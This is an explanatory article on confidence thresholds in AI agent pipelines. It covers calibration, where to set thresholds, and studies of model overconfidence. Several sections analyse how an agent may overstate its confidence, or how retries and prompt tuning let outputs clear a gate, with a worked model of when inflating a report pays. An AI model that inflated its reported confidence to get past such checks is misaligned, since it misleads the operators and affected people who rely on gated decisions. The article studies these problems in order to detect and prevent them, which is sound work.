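# Confidence thresholds in AI agent pipelines and the incentive to overstate certainty

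## What a confidence gate is

A confidence gate is a rule in an automated pipeline that accepts an AI agent's output if a score attached to it reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the rule blocks the output, sends it back for another try, or passes it to a human. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in several steps, looking things up and using software tools. The score is often the agent's own statement of how likely it is to be right. Gates let an organisation automate the easy part of a workload and keep its people for the rest. But as with the significance threshold in published research, there is a worry that if only confident outputs get through, agents may come to report more confidence than they should.

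*Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes such a pipeline for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. An agent gathers evidence on a household, calculates its eligibility and drafts a determination. Policy code outside the agent lets it approve the case alone only if the case is a renewal, the household's income has not changed, and the confidence_score field is 0.92 or higher. A renewal that scores 0.91 goes to a caseworker. Another rule forbids automatic approval whenever income has changed, regardless of the score. Mistakes are expensive because states face federal sanctions once their SNAP error rates pass 6%.

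AWS doesn't say where the 0.92 comes from. A pipeline can compute a probability from the model's output tokens, or ask a separate checker for a score. The simplest method, which works with any model, is to ask the agent how confident it is. Self-reported confidence is the agent's stated probability of being right, in words or numbers. Agno's *Human routing and eval*, documentation for a framework for building agents, describes an agent that reads an invoice and labels its confidence in each field it extracts. If any label is "low", the code sends the invoice to a human queue. Otherwise, the invoice goes straight into the database.

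### Calibration and discrimination

A gate's usefulness depends on the score's calibration and discrimination, and a score can have one without the other. A score is calibrated when the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, 80% of the answers an agent marks 0.80 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level.

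Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and reports 0.80 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a gate can't use its reports to separate right answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.75 lets all 100 answers through, including the 20 mistakes, and a threshold of 0.90 lets none through. A second agent also gets 80 right, but it reports 0.96 on 75 questions, of which it gets 72 right, and 0.32 on the other 25, of which it gets 8 right. This agent is just as well calibrated (72/75 is 0.96 and 8/25 is 0.32), but a threshold of 0.90 now accepts 75 answers with only three mistakes. The other 25 go to a human, whose review is worth paying for because 17 of them are wrong.

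The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The agent that always reports 0.80 has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other agent has an AUROC of about 0.88.

Of the two faults, poor calibration is much easier to repair. If the better agent had reported 0.99 and 0.85 instead of 0.96 and 0.32, it would have been badly overconfident, but anyone with a record of its past answers could have converted the scores back to accurate ones. That correction can't help the agent that reports 0.80 for everything, because identical scores don't separate its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

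Alves and Vermeersch (2026) report an example of this in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They tested a small open model, with two billion parameters, on 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage that contained the answer. The model got about 80% right. When prompted to state its confidence, it gave scores that typically differed from its accuracy by only 7 percentage points. But it used just eight distinct values, its AUROC was 0.57, and no threshold gave a set of accepted answers that was at least 90% right, so a gate with that target could automate nothing. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether each answer was right. The classifier was much worse calibrated, with a gap of 22 points, but its AUROC was 0.88, and a gate using its scores could automate 85.5% of the answers at the same target.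 A standard rescaling then cut the gap to less than one point without changing the order of the scores. A model this small is a poor guide to how well larger models can report their own confidence, but a gate's score shouldn't be judged by calibration error alone, whatever the model's size.

### Where to put the threshold

A rational user would set the threshold by comparing what delegation saves with what failure costs. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, work this out for a user who can either do a task herself or hand it to an agent. Success is worth r to her. Doing the task herself costs effort e and always succeeds, so it leaves her with r − e. Delegating costs a smaller amount c and succeeds with probability p, so on average it leaves her with pr − c. She should delegate when

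pr − c > r − e, which rearranges to p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

With r = 100, e = 40 and c = 10, delegation saves her 30. That is 30% of the value of success, so she can tolerate a 30% chance of failure, and the threshold is 0.70. At that threshold, both options leave her with 60.

The threshold rises considerably with the stakes. If the costs stay the same and r rises to 1,000, the threshold becomes 0.97. The formula also assumes that failure means only a wasted fee and a missing result, which understates the risk of an agent that can pay out money or delete files. If failure does additional damage d, the threshold becomes 1 − (e − c)/(r + d), so damage of 200 in the original example raises it from 0.70 to 0.90. A tool's default threshold can therefore suit only users whose costs resemble the ones its makers had in mind.

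All of this assumes that the number the gate reads equals p, the true chance of success. Arghal and colleagues distinguish the two. Their agent is calibrated by assumption, meaning it knows its true chance of success, but it may report a different number. Their user acts on the chance of success given the report, after allowing for how such agents tend to report. A gate written in code compares the reported number with 0.70 without making that adjustment.

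Overstated and understated confidence both leave the user worse off, but only overstatement gets the agent's output accepted. If the true chance is 0.55 and the agent reports 0.75, the gate opens and the user gets 45 on average, when she would have got 60 by doing the work herself. If the true chance is 0.75 and the agent reports 0.65, she does the work herself and gets 60, when delegating would have got her 65 on average.

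### Gates in use

Cloud providers teach this design as ordinary practice. Microsoft has a training module for engineers on "confidence-threshold escalation architectures". In one quiz question, a customer-service agent proposes a $350 return exception with a confidence of 0.91, above the escalation threshold of 0.75. The request still goes to a person, because anything above $200 does. In an example on Microsoft's developer community site, a language model combines the findings of several specialist components into a risk score, and a fixed rule sends everything above 0.6 to an analyst and resolves the rest automatically. This gate works the same way, except that it lets low scores through instead of high ones.

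AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* summarises a conference session that listed three signals that a human checkpoint is ready for automation. One is that the agent's outputs consistently score above a chosen confidence threshold, at which point manual review of those outputs "stops providing value". On this advice, a run of high scores helps justify removing the reviewer, as well as letting the current outputs through.

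AWS's security guidance, *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, is more cautious about relying on an agent's confidence. It treats a low score as a useful warning when a reviewer is checking whether a recommendation is correct. It rates the score as less useful when the reviewer has to decide whether to permit a high-risk action, because an agent would not have proposed an action it thought was wrong. For those decisions, it recommends signals from outside the agent, such as anomaly detection and policy checks. This reasoning holds if nearly every proposal arrives with high confidence, since the score then does little to distinguish one proposal from another.

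Code review is the other place where gates are common. Review agents list the bugs they think they have found in a proposed change to a program, and developers want a filter because many of these turn out to be false alarms. The plugin listing for Anthropic's *Code Review* describes five agents that examine a change in parallel. The plugin scores each finding from 0 to 100 and posts only those that reach a threshold. In late November 2026 the listed default was still 80, and users can change it. The listing does not specify whether the agent that found a bug also scores it, so agents may be scoring their own findings. Anthropic also has a newer managed service of the same name. According to its documentation, a verification step checks each candidate bug against the code's actual behaviour, and the service then ranks the remaining bugs by severity.

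Agents in the review tool Quorum report their own confidence between 0 and 1, and by default the tool drops every finding below 0.75. *A confidence floor is the cheapest noise filter you have* (2026) explains the company's choice of threshold, using a replay of 1,200 internal review runs. A threshold of 0.75 removed 38% of the findings that maintainers had dismissed and lost 3.7% of those they had accepted. A threshold of 0.85 removed 61% of the dismissed findings but lost 18.4% of the accepted ones, which the company judged too many. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the company admits that some findings were confident but wrong. It repeats the analysis whenever its default model changes, because calibration varies between models.

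### How much information the scores carry

Confidence gates are popular, but there is little evidence about them from outside the vendors. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small study from 2026, tested whether an agent can pick out the decisions that need human review by reporting low confidence. It covered 2,004 decisions by two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software bugs). Confidence was a meaningful signal on the structured question-answering tasks but of little value on the software engineering tasks. The author trusts this difference more than the exact estimates, which is reasonable given an average of only about 250 decisions for each pairing of model and benchmark. The study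 also compared reported confidence with self-consistency, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. That comparison used only 110 cases, and the author calls it exploratory.

A larger set of question-answering data fits the more favourable half of that result. The maintainer of Lelu, an open-source tool that decides what agents may do, realised that the tool relied on model confidence without evidence that this worked, and tested it on 321,105 answers from 15 chat models. The results appear in a funding proposal, Manifund's *A benchmark for whether AI agent actions can be gated*. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.71 overall, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.569 for Mixtral, so a team that tunes its threshold on one model and then switches to a cheaper one could lose most of the gate's value without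 noticing. The maintainer's larger complaint is that deployed gates guard actions, such as sending an email or moving money, rather than answers to trivia. The proposal treats it as an open question whether confidence predicts failure for those actions.

The partial answer for programming agents is discouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks typically require changes to several files. They then had a fresh agent, built on the same model, inspect each finished patch and estimate the chance that it worked.

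| Model | Mean predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The AUROC figures are rough because they come from only 100 tasks, and the intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 both include 0.5. But under this kind of review, 72% of the estimates for failed patches were 0.70 or higher, so a gate at the threshold derived above would have accepted most of the failures. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and the figures may well have improved.

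No gate used these estimates, and none of the reviewing agent's goals, its own or assigned, depended on the number. The result therefore shows overconfidence rather than inflation. Inflation means reporting more confidence than the same agent reports, or is known to have, when nothing depends on the report. A gate might add inflation to the existing overconfidence, and an experiment has to compare reports with and without a gate to tell them apart.

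### The significance threshold

Academic publishing is the best-documented case of people working under a gate. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, a convention that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1920s, and significant results have long been easier to publish. A test of an effect that does not exist passes this threshold about one time in twenty. P-hacking is trying different analyses, or collecting more data, until a result is significant. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests on effects that do not exist has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. If the paper reports only that result, its p-value can be calculated correctly, but readers cannot know about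 the other nineteen tests.

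## Ways a report can come to clear a gate

Confidence reports, like p-values, can mislead even when each one is reported honestly. A report can end up above a threshold in at least six ways, which have different effects on the distribution of reports and on the accuracy of outputs just above the threshold.

| Route | Distribution of reports | Accuracy just above the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence without a gate | Too high everywhere, wherever the threshold is | Lower than stated, and equally so just below |
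| Inflation in response to the gate | Higher because of the gate, often with a surplus just above it | Falls, sometimes only slightly |
| Rerunning until a run passes | More passes, with the failed runs out of sight | Steady if all tasks are alike, otherwise falls |
| Tuning the prompt | Jumps when the prompt changes | Falls if the answers are no better |
| Honest extra work | Can pile up just above the gate | Holds up |
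| Heaping on round numbers | Spikes at values like 0.95, gate or no gate | Whatever the accuracy of the spike is |

### Overconfidence without a gate

Like the agents that reviewed finished patches, models in debates overstate their confidence even when nothing depends on it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning after each of its speeches. The bets averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In all 60 debates, both sides finished with bets above 50%.

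Two calibrated debaters could occasionally both think they were ahead, because neither had seen the other's closing speech when it placed its last bet. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go slightly too far in calling this kind of mutual confidence logically impossible. But only one side can win, so the bets of calibrated debaters must average 50%, and the bets here averaged 83%. The argument doesn't depend on who won, which matters because the AI judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

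These bets didn't pass through a gate, but one set at 0.75 would have been little use. In 37 of the debates, both final bets were above 75%, so the gate would have accepted both predictions of victory when one had to be wrong. The same problem appears in ordinary question answering. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the items in one question set and 93% in another. Failing at a task doesn't necessarily make a model less overconfident. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes a study in which Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

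This overconfidence doesn't depend on the threshold. With a gate at 0.80, reports of 0.78 are about as exaggerated as reports of 0.82, and moving the gate to 0.90 doesn't change the reports. An operator who finds that outputs reported just above 0.80 are right only 55% of the time can't yet conclude that the gate caused the exaggeration.

### Inflation in response to the gate

An agent may inflate every confidence report, or only those that would otherwise fall slightly below the threshold. In the second case, few reports will be just below the threshold and many will be just above it, and this pattern will shift if the threshold does.

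When an agent slightly overstates its confidence to clear a gate, accuracy just above the gate may barely change. Suppose a calibrated agent gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.82 and another 100 a confidence of 0.77, then raises half of the lower group to 0.82 to clear a gate at 0.80. Of the 150 answers now above the gate, about 80% are right, compared with 82% before. If the 50 raised answers had warranted a confidence of only 0.50, accuracy would have dropped to 71%. Small overstatements near a threshold are therefore easier to find by counting the reports just above it than by grading answers.

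An audience alone apparently does not make models inflate their stated confidence. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves, opening bets averaged 64.1% in private and 63.5% when the opponent could see them. But showing a bet to an opponent is not the same as having to clear a gate, so experiments that attach consequences to the report are a better test.

### Rerunning until a run passes

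Suppose an honest run passes the gate with probability 0.2, and the pipeline allows five tries at each task. The chance that at least one run passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Retries have more than tripled the chance of passing, although no report was false.

How retries affect accuracy depends on whether the tasks differ in difficulty. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the result for independent attempts that all have the same chances. If each attempt passes with probability s, and is both wrong and passes with probability b, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is b/s, however many tries the pipeline allows. For example, if s = 0.2 and b = 0.04, then with one try, 20 of every 100 tasks pass and 4 of the accepted outputs are wrong. With five tries, 67 pass and about 13 are wrong. The error rate is 20% either way, but with five tries the pipeline accepts more than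 three times as many wrong outputs.

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and in that case retrying also lowers accuracy. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 0.3 probability of passing on each run, and 90% of the passing answers are right. The other half are hard, with a pass probability of 0.1, and only 50% of the passing answers are right. With a single try, 20% of tasks pass and 80% of the accepted answers are right, so a report of 0.80 on each of them would be calibrated. With five tries, 62% of tasks pass and accuracy is 77%. With unlimited tries, every task passes and accuracy falls to 70%. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so later passes come increasingly from hard tasks.

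Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this in programming tasks where the gate was a set of automatic tests instead of a confidence score. They used a longer, hidden set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the tasks still unsolved after a few attempts were mostly hard ones. If the harm from accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. A small experiment in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) had more mixed results. Answers that passed after the first attempt were wrong more often than those that passed at the first attempt for a model called Ornith (8 of 15, compared with 17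 of 54), but not for Gemma (2 of 13, compared with 9 of 49).

Rerunning an agent until it reports enough confidence can still improve accuracy. In *BrowseConf*, by Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), agents search the web for answers to difficult questions and start again, up to ten attempts in all, until their stated confidence reaches a threshold. If no attempt reaches it, the loop returns the most confident answer. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy over all questions on one benchmark rose from 33.8% to 52.1%, with fewer than four attempts on average. This worked because stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Answers with a stated confidence below 70% were almost never right. But stated confidence was far too high, and even the better of the two models was right only 53% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90–94%. Ou and colleagues therefore chose the threshold using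 accuracy measured on separate questions.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a retry loop is built to return only output that has passed its check. The errors that get through are those that the generator tends to make and the checker tends to miss. There is good reason to expect many of these when the checker is the agent's own confidence. If the log keeps only the accepted run, its readers can't see the failed attempts, just as readers of a paper that omits nineteen failed tests can't see those failures.

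### Tuning the prompt

A developer can choose a prompt that gets more reports through the gate as easily as a loop can choose a run that passes. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to count objects and state its confidence. With a plain prompt, the answers it marked 100% were right about half the time. When they added a sentence telling the model to be very cautious and give most answers low confidence, the answers it still marked 100% were right about 90% of the time. They also wrote prompts that push the model towards confidence, so a developer who thinks too many outputs are going to human review may be able to reduce the number by adding a few words to the prompt.

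Wording also matters beyond GPT-3.5, which is an old model. *Screen Before You Interpret* compared 17 methods of asking for confidence. Depending on the method, 19% to 60% of cases failed a check on whether a cut-off at 90 gave a usable signal.

A developer can choose a prompt that clears the gate without intending to cheat. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, warn that researchers who analyse data with language models may adjust their prompts, deliberately or not, until they get the results they expected. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in embedding models, which convert text into numbers for tasks such as search. Most had published scores above their own median across a range of prompts. The paper notes that a developer may simply have reported the score from the prompt that worked best. Likewise, someone who tries ten confidence prompts and keeps the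 one with an acceptable pass rate may regard this as ordinary debugging.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some evidence that wording matters less than this. When it varied the prompt that asks for confidence, the reports stayed correlated at about 0.91 on average, though small models were less stable. But correlated reports can still clear a gate at different rates. Adding 0.10 to every report keeps a correlation of 1 with the original reports and can move a large share of outputs over the threshold.

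### Honest extra work

An agent that falls short of a gate may also search again, find a better source and correct its answer. Its confidence and its chance of being right then rise together, as the gate's designers hoped. If the agent works only until its honest estimate reaches a threshold of 0.80, it will produce many reports just above 0.80 and few just below, which may look suspicious. A surplus just above a threshold is therefore not proof of gaming unless accuracy has also fallen.

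Extra work builds on the earlier attempts, whereas rerunning discards them. Suppose an agent answers "Lisbon" on two hesitant attempts and "Porto" on a confident third. The first two attempts are some evidence against Porto, and a loop that starts from scratch ignores it. Keeping such evidence does not always help, though. Ou and colleagues also tried passing a summary of each failed attempt to the next one. With gpt-oss-120b, this saved some attempts, but accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 52.1% when starting afresh. Showing the agent its rejected answers and asking for a different one gave 54.5%.

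Stricter gates may encourage more honest work. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models applicants who can either improve their qualifications or manipulate how they appear. When improving takes little enough effort, many unqualified applicants still manipulate under a low threshold, but under a higher one, improving is the only viable option for most of them. For an AI agent, the corresponding condition is that another search takes little effort and is likely to help.

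### Heaping on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, with no gate to clear. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions, and 85% of those answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct.

GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its outputs. A gate at 0.95 would accept all of these and a gate at 0.96 would block them, without any change in the model's behaviour. A cluster at the threshold can also look like a response to the threshold when it has another cause. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models follow stated scoring rules, SmolLM3 gave a confidence of exactly 75 on 32–75% of items. One of the study's thresholds was 0.75, but 75 is also a round number,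 so the cluster alone can't show that the threshold caused it. Any test for distortion near a gate has to allow for clustering at round numbers.

### Does gaming require intent?

Threshold gaming is any change in reports or work that raises the chance of clearing a gate without a matching rise in the chance of being right. A reasonable test of "matching" is whether the outputs that clear because of the change are right as often as those that would have cleared anyway. By this test, rerunning the mixed tasks above is mild gaming, because the extra passes are right 75% of the time, compared with 80% for the original ones. Rerunning identical tasks is not gaming. Longstanding overconfidence doesn't count either, because it isn't a change.

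The definition leaves out intent, as does the classical definition of manipulation in strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to rules used to make decisions about them. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), the classical approach treats manipulation as changing a feature while the true label stays the same.

An agent may check one more source only because the gate requires it. This is still a real check if the source could have changed the agent's answer. But if the agent picks a source that it knows repeats the first one, it raises the evidence count without improving accuracy. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) argues that the distinction between gaming and improvement is causal, and asks whether rewarding punctuality makes employees more productive. An operator can likewise find out whether the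 extra source improves accuracy by running the same tasks with and without it and grading the answers.

A harder case is a model that has never seen the threshold but was selected in training for passing it. It may report 0.85 out of habit whether or not there is a gate. Comparing its reports with and without a gate would then show no difference, so it would look like an ordinary overconfident model. Although no run involves a decision to mislead anyone, this still counts as gaming under the definition if training raised the reports without a matching gain in accuracy. Detecting it requires a comparison with the model before that training.

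A model can also report 0.8 because the prompt mentions 0.8. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told six models that a text had two more errors than it did. The four GPT and Claude models repeated the false number in 93–100% of their outputs, while the two Gemini models never did. In one text with four errors, GPT-4o found one error when given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. Yang can't say whether the cause is anchoring, imitation or obedience, but the distortion is the same in each case.

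Repeating a suggested number may be reasonable. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that a model ignored a suggested number when it knew the answer, but returned it almost exactly when the question concerned an invented quantity and the suggestion was the only information it had. A model with little idea of its own reliability might treat a threshold in the prompt in the same way. If its reported confidence rises to 0.80 as a result but its answers are no better, this counts as gaming under the definition, although "gaming" is a harsh word for it.

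Leaving out intent makes the definition usable. An agent can intend to overstate only if it has a private estimate that differs from its report, and such estimates seem to be weak. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models choose between answering a question and handing it to a teammate, which let them use their uncertainty without stating it. Many did so to some extent, but the correlation between choosing to answer and having got the question right earlier never exceeded about 0.3 after controlling for visible signs of difficulty. Written reasoning can also be checked for intent. In the debates with public bets, when a model's private reasoning gave a number, the bet differed from it about a fifth of the time and was usually higher. But only 40–50% of the reasoning across the debates contained a number. A definition based on effects also covers developers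 and retry loops, which may produce the distortion without any false report from the agent.

Defining overstatement as reported confidence that exceeds actual accuracy treats different behaviors as the same. An agent that privately estimates 0.60 and reports 0.90 to pass a gate has been dishonest, yet under this definition it hasn't overstated its confidence if such answers turn out to be right 90% of the time. The definition also doesn't help identify the remedy, which depends on why the model gave the number. A model that copies 0.80 from its prompt should stop when the developer removes the number, but one that reports more confidence than it has in order to pass may well find a way around the next gate too.

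## Why a gate can pay for inflated reports

A gate gives an agent a reason to overstate its confidence if four things are true. The agent gains something when the gate accepts its output. Acceptance depends on the confidence it reports. The agent can change that report without changing its answer. Any penalty for an accepted mistake is too small, or comes too late, to cancel the gain. An agent that maximises its reward will then overstate its confidence when an honest report would fall short of the threshold, much as a researcher with a p-value of 0.06 has a reason to try another analysis. All four premises are open to dispute, and the most doubtful is that the agent gains anything from acceptance.

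### Whether the agent gains from acceptance

A significant result may get a researcher a publication and eventually a job. A deployed language model gets nothing comparable, because its weights stay the same whether its output goes into the database or to a caseworker. If nothing good or bad can happen to the model, a gate can't give it an incentive, and any overconfidence near the threshold must be ordinary miscalibration.

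Training is one way a model could acquire an incentive to pass the gate. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose a developer rewards runs that pass a gate at 0.80. If two runs give the same answer but report confidence of 0.85 and 0.75, only the first earns the reward, so training makes high reports more likely. The model then inflates its confidence in deployment, even though nothing there rewards inflation.

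Common training rewards do little to discourage overstated confidence. The simplest of those compared in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 whether it states 0.60 or 0.99, so even a small extra reward for clearing a gate would favor overstating. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning objectives often erode calibration.

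Training on human preferences may also favour confident outputs. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. But the paper also cites a finding that numerical confidence reports become better calibrated after this kind of training, so the penalty for hedged prose need not carry over to numbers.

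Training can produce inflation aimed at a particular threshold only if the decisions of that gate, or a similar one, feed back into the training. A general preference for confident answers produces just ordinary overconfidence, and a model trained against one gate may keep its reporting habits after the threshold moves.

A prompt can also give a model a stake in having its answer accepted. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed each agent's answer and evidence, then asked for its confidence again under different stated payoffs. When the agent's payoff depended on being selected, and selection depended on its reported confidence, that confidence was on average 0.218 higher than under a neutral request. A model can therefore behave as if it had a lasting interest in acceptance even when it has none. Few operators would write a payoff table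 into a prompt, but an instruction to resolve as many cases as possible without escalation sets a similar objective. This milder wording might have a much smaller effect.

### The other premises

Acceptance depends on the report almost by definition, but operators can weaken the link. In the food-assistance pipeline described earlier, a high score is enough for approval only in renewals with unchanged income, so inflation can affect fewer cases. Operators can also correct reports using the agent's past record, so an agent that inflates every report by a steady amount gains only until the next correction. But a gate written in code usually uses the reported number without adjusting it.

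Research on model internals challenges the idea that the agent controls its report. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably. This makes a stated 0.95 look more automatic than chosen. But the incentive argument requires only that reports respond to rewards or instructions, and automatic reports can do that. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the reported confidence changed while the answers stayed the same. The objection matters more for which reports the agent inflates. An agent with no usable private estimate can't identify the reports that would narrowly miss the gate, so it is more likely to raise them all.

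The penalty needed for accepted mistakes depends on the gate's threshold. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz, devised by Kalai and co-authors, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The same arithmetic applies to a gate, with acceptance in place of answering. At a threshold of 0.80, an accepted mistake must lose the agent four times as many points as an accepted right answer earns. At 0.95, it must lose 19 times as many. If the penalty only equals the reward, the agent gains on average from acceptance whenever its chance of being right is above 0.50.

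Penalties also tend to arrive late. An auditor may find an error months after the gate accepted it, when the run has ended and the model version is no longer in use. Small exaggerations take especially long to detect. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the number of graded outcomes needed to detect inflation grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting an exaggeration of 0.05 takes about four times as many as detecting one of 0.10. An operator who detects inflation may stop using the agent altogether, and that threat could in principle keep reports honest. The Confidence Game, discussed below, models this possibility.

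### Proper scoring rules

An obvious way to penalize errors is to score the reports themselves. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

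If an agent believes its answer has a probability q of being right and reports r, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q) reflects the agent's uncertainty about its answer and does not depend on the report. The term (r − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the report equals the belief and quadruples when the gap between them doubles. An agent with a belief of 0.70 expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 0.70, 0.22 if it reports 0.80 and 0.25 if it reports 0.90.

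A proper score penalizes small lies very lightly. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out a representation theorem by Schervish that helps explain why. The theorem treats a proper score as the total loss that a forecast causes a crowd of decision makers, each of whom acts only if the forecast is above their own threshold. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. Reporting 0.72 instead of 0.70 misleads only the decision makers with thresholds between those numbers, who are few and were nearly indifferent about acting.

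### What the gate adds

Now suppose the agent also receives a bonus B if its report reaches a threshold t, while its Brier score counts against it with weight w. If its belief q is already at or above t, honesty earns the bonus and the best score. If q is below t, the cheapest way to get the bonus is to report exactly t, since a higher report adds to the cost and earns nothing more. The lie pays when

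B > w(t − q)², which is the same as t − q < √(B/w).

With B = 1, w = 25 and t = 0.80, √(B/w) is 0.20, so the agent reports every belief between 0.60 and 0.80 as 0.80.

| True belief | Expected cost of reporting 0.80 | Net gain from the lie | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 or 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
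| 0.90 | – | – | 0.90 |

If the agent's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an honest agent gets 20% of its outputs through this gate, and 90% of those are right. The inflating agent gets 40% through, and 80% of those are right. Of the outputs it marks exactly 0.80, only 70% are right.

Increasing the weight w on the score narrows the range of beliefs for which an agent gains by lying, but however large w is, an agent whose belief is close enough to the threshold still gains. Halving the range takes four times the weight. Zhou and colleagues prove the same result for pipelines that select the highest-scoring agents, where the threshold depends on what the other agents report. Consistent with this, adding a Brier score to the payoffs in their experiment cut the average inflation from 0.218 to 0.070, but 52% of the eligible agents still crossed the cut-off for selection, compared with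 96% without the score.

Economists knew about this problem before anyone asked language models for their confidence. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above a threshold. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. A proper score alone doesn't keep the forecast honest, because the forecaster also cares which venue the mayor picks. Boutilier shows that the mayor can restore honesty with payments that offset the forecaster's stake, provided she knows what it is. This condition is hard to meet for a language model, whose stake, if it has one, comes from its training or its prompt.

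### Bunching at the gate, and when there is none

The agent in the table never reports a number between 0.60 and 0.80. When its belief falls in that range, it reports 0.80, so a chart of its reports has a spike at the gate and a gap below it. The spike exists because the reward jumps at a single point. If the chance of acceptance rose in proportion to the report instead, the same agent would add B/(2w), or 0.02, to every belief up to 0.98. Anyone who knew that figure could subtract it to recover the honest reports. They can't do this with a gate, because a report of 0.80 could come from a belief of 0.61 or 0.79.

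This pattern depends on larger overstatements being penalized more. Suppose there is no Brier score, and the agent earns 1 for an accepted right answer and loses 1 for an accepted wrong one. It then gains from acceptance at any belief above 0.50, and reports of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 all earn it the same. The inflated reports might end up at 0.95 because the model uses that number often, with no spike at 0.80. Reports would still be missing from the whole range between 0.50 and 0.80, but a model that already puts most of its answers above 0.90 would have had few reports there to begin with. Bunching can therefore be evidence of inflation, but its absence is weak evidence of honesty, especially in pipelines that never score the reported confidence itself.

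Lovén and Tarkoma raise the objection that none of this harms the operator, because the inflation is predictable and the operator can set the gate higher to allow for it. In their example, a principal should approve anything with at least a 0.40 chance of success, and B/w is 0.09, so an agent will exaggerate by up to 0.30 to win approval. With the gate at 0.70, the agents that clear it are exactly those with a true chance of at least 0.40, so every decision is right even though the reports are false.

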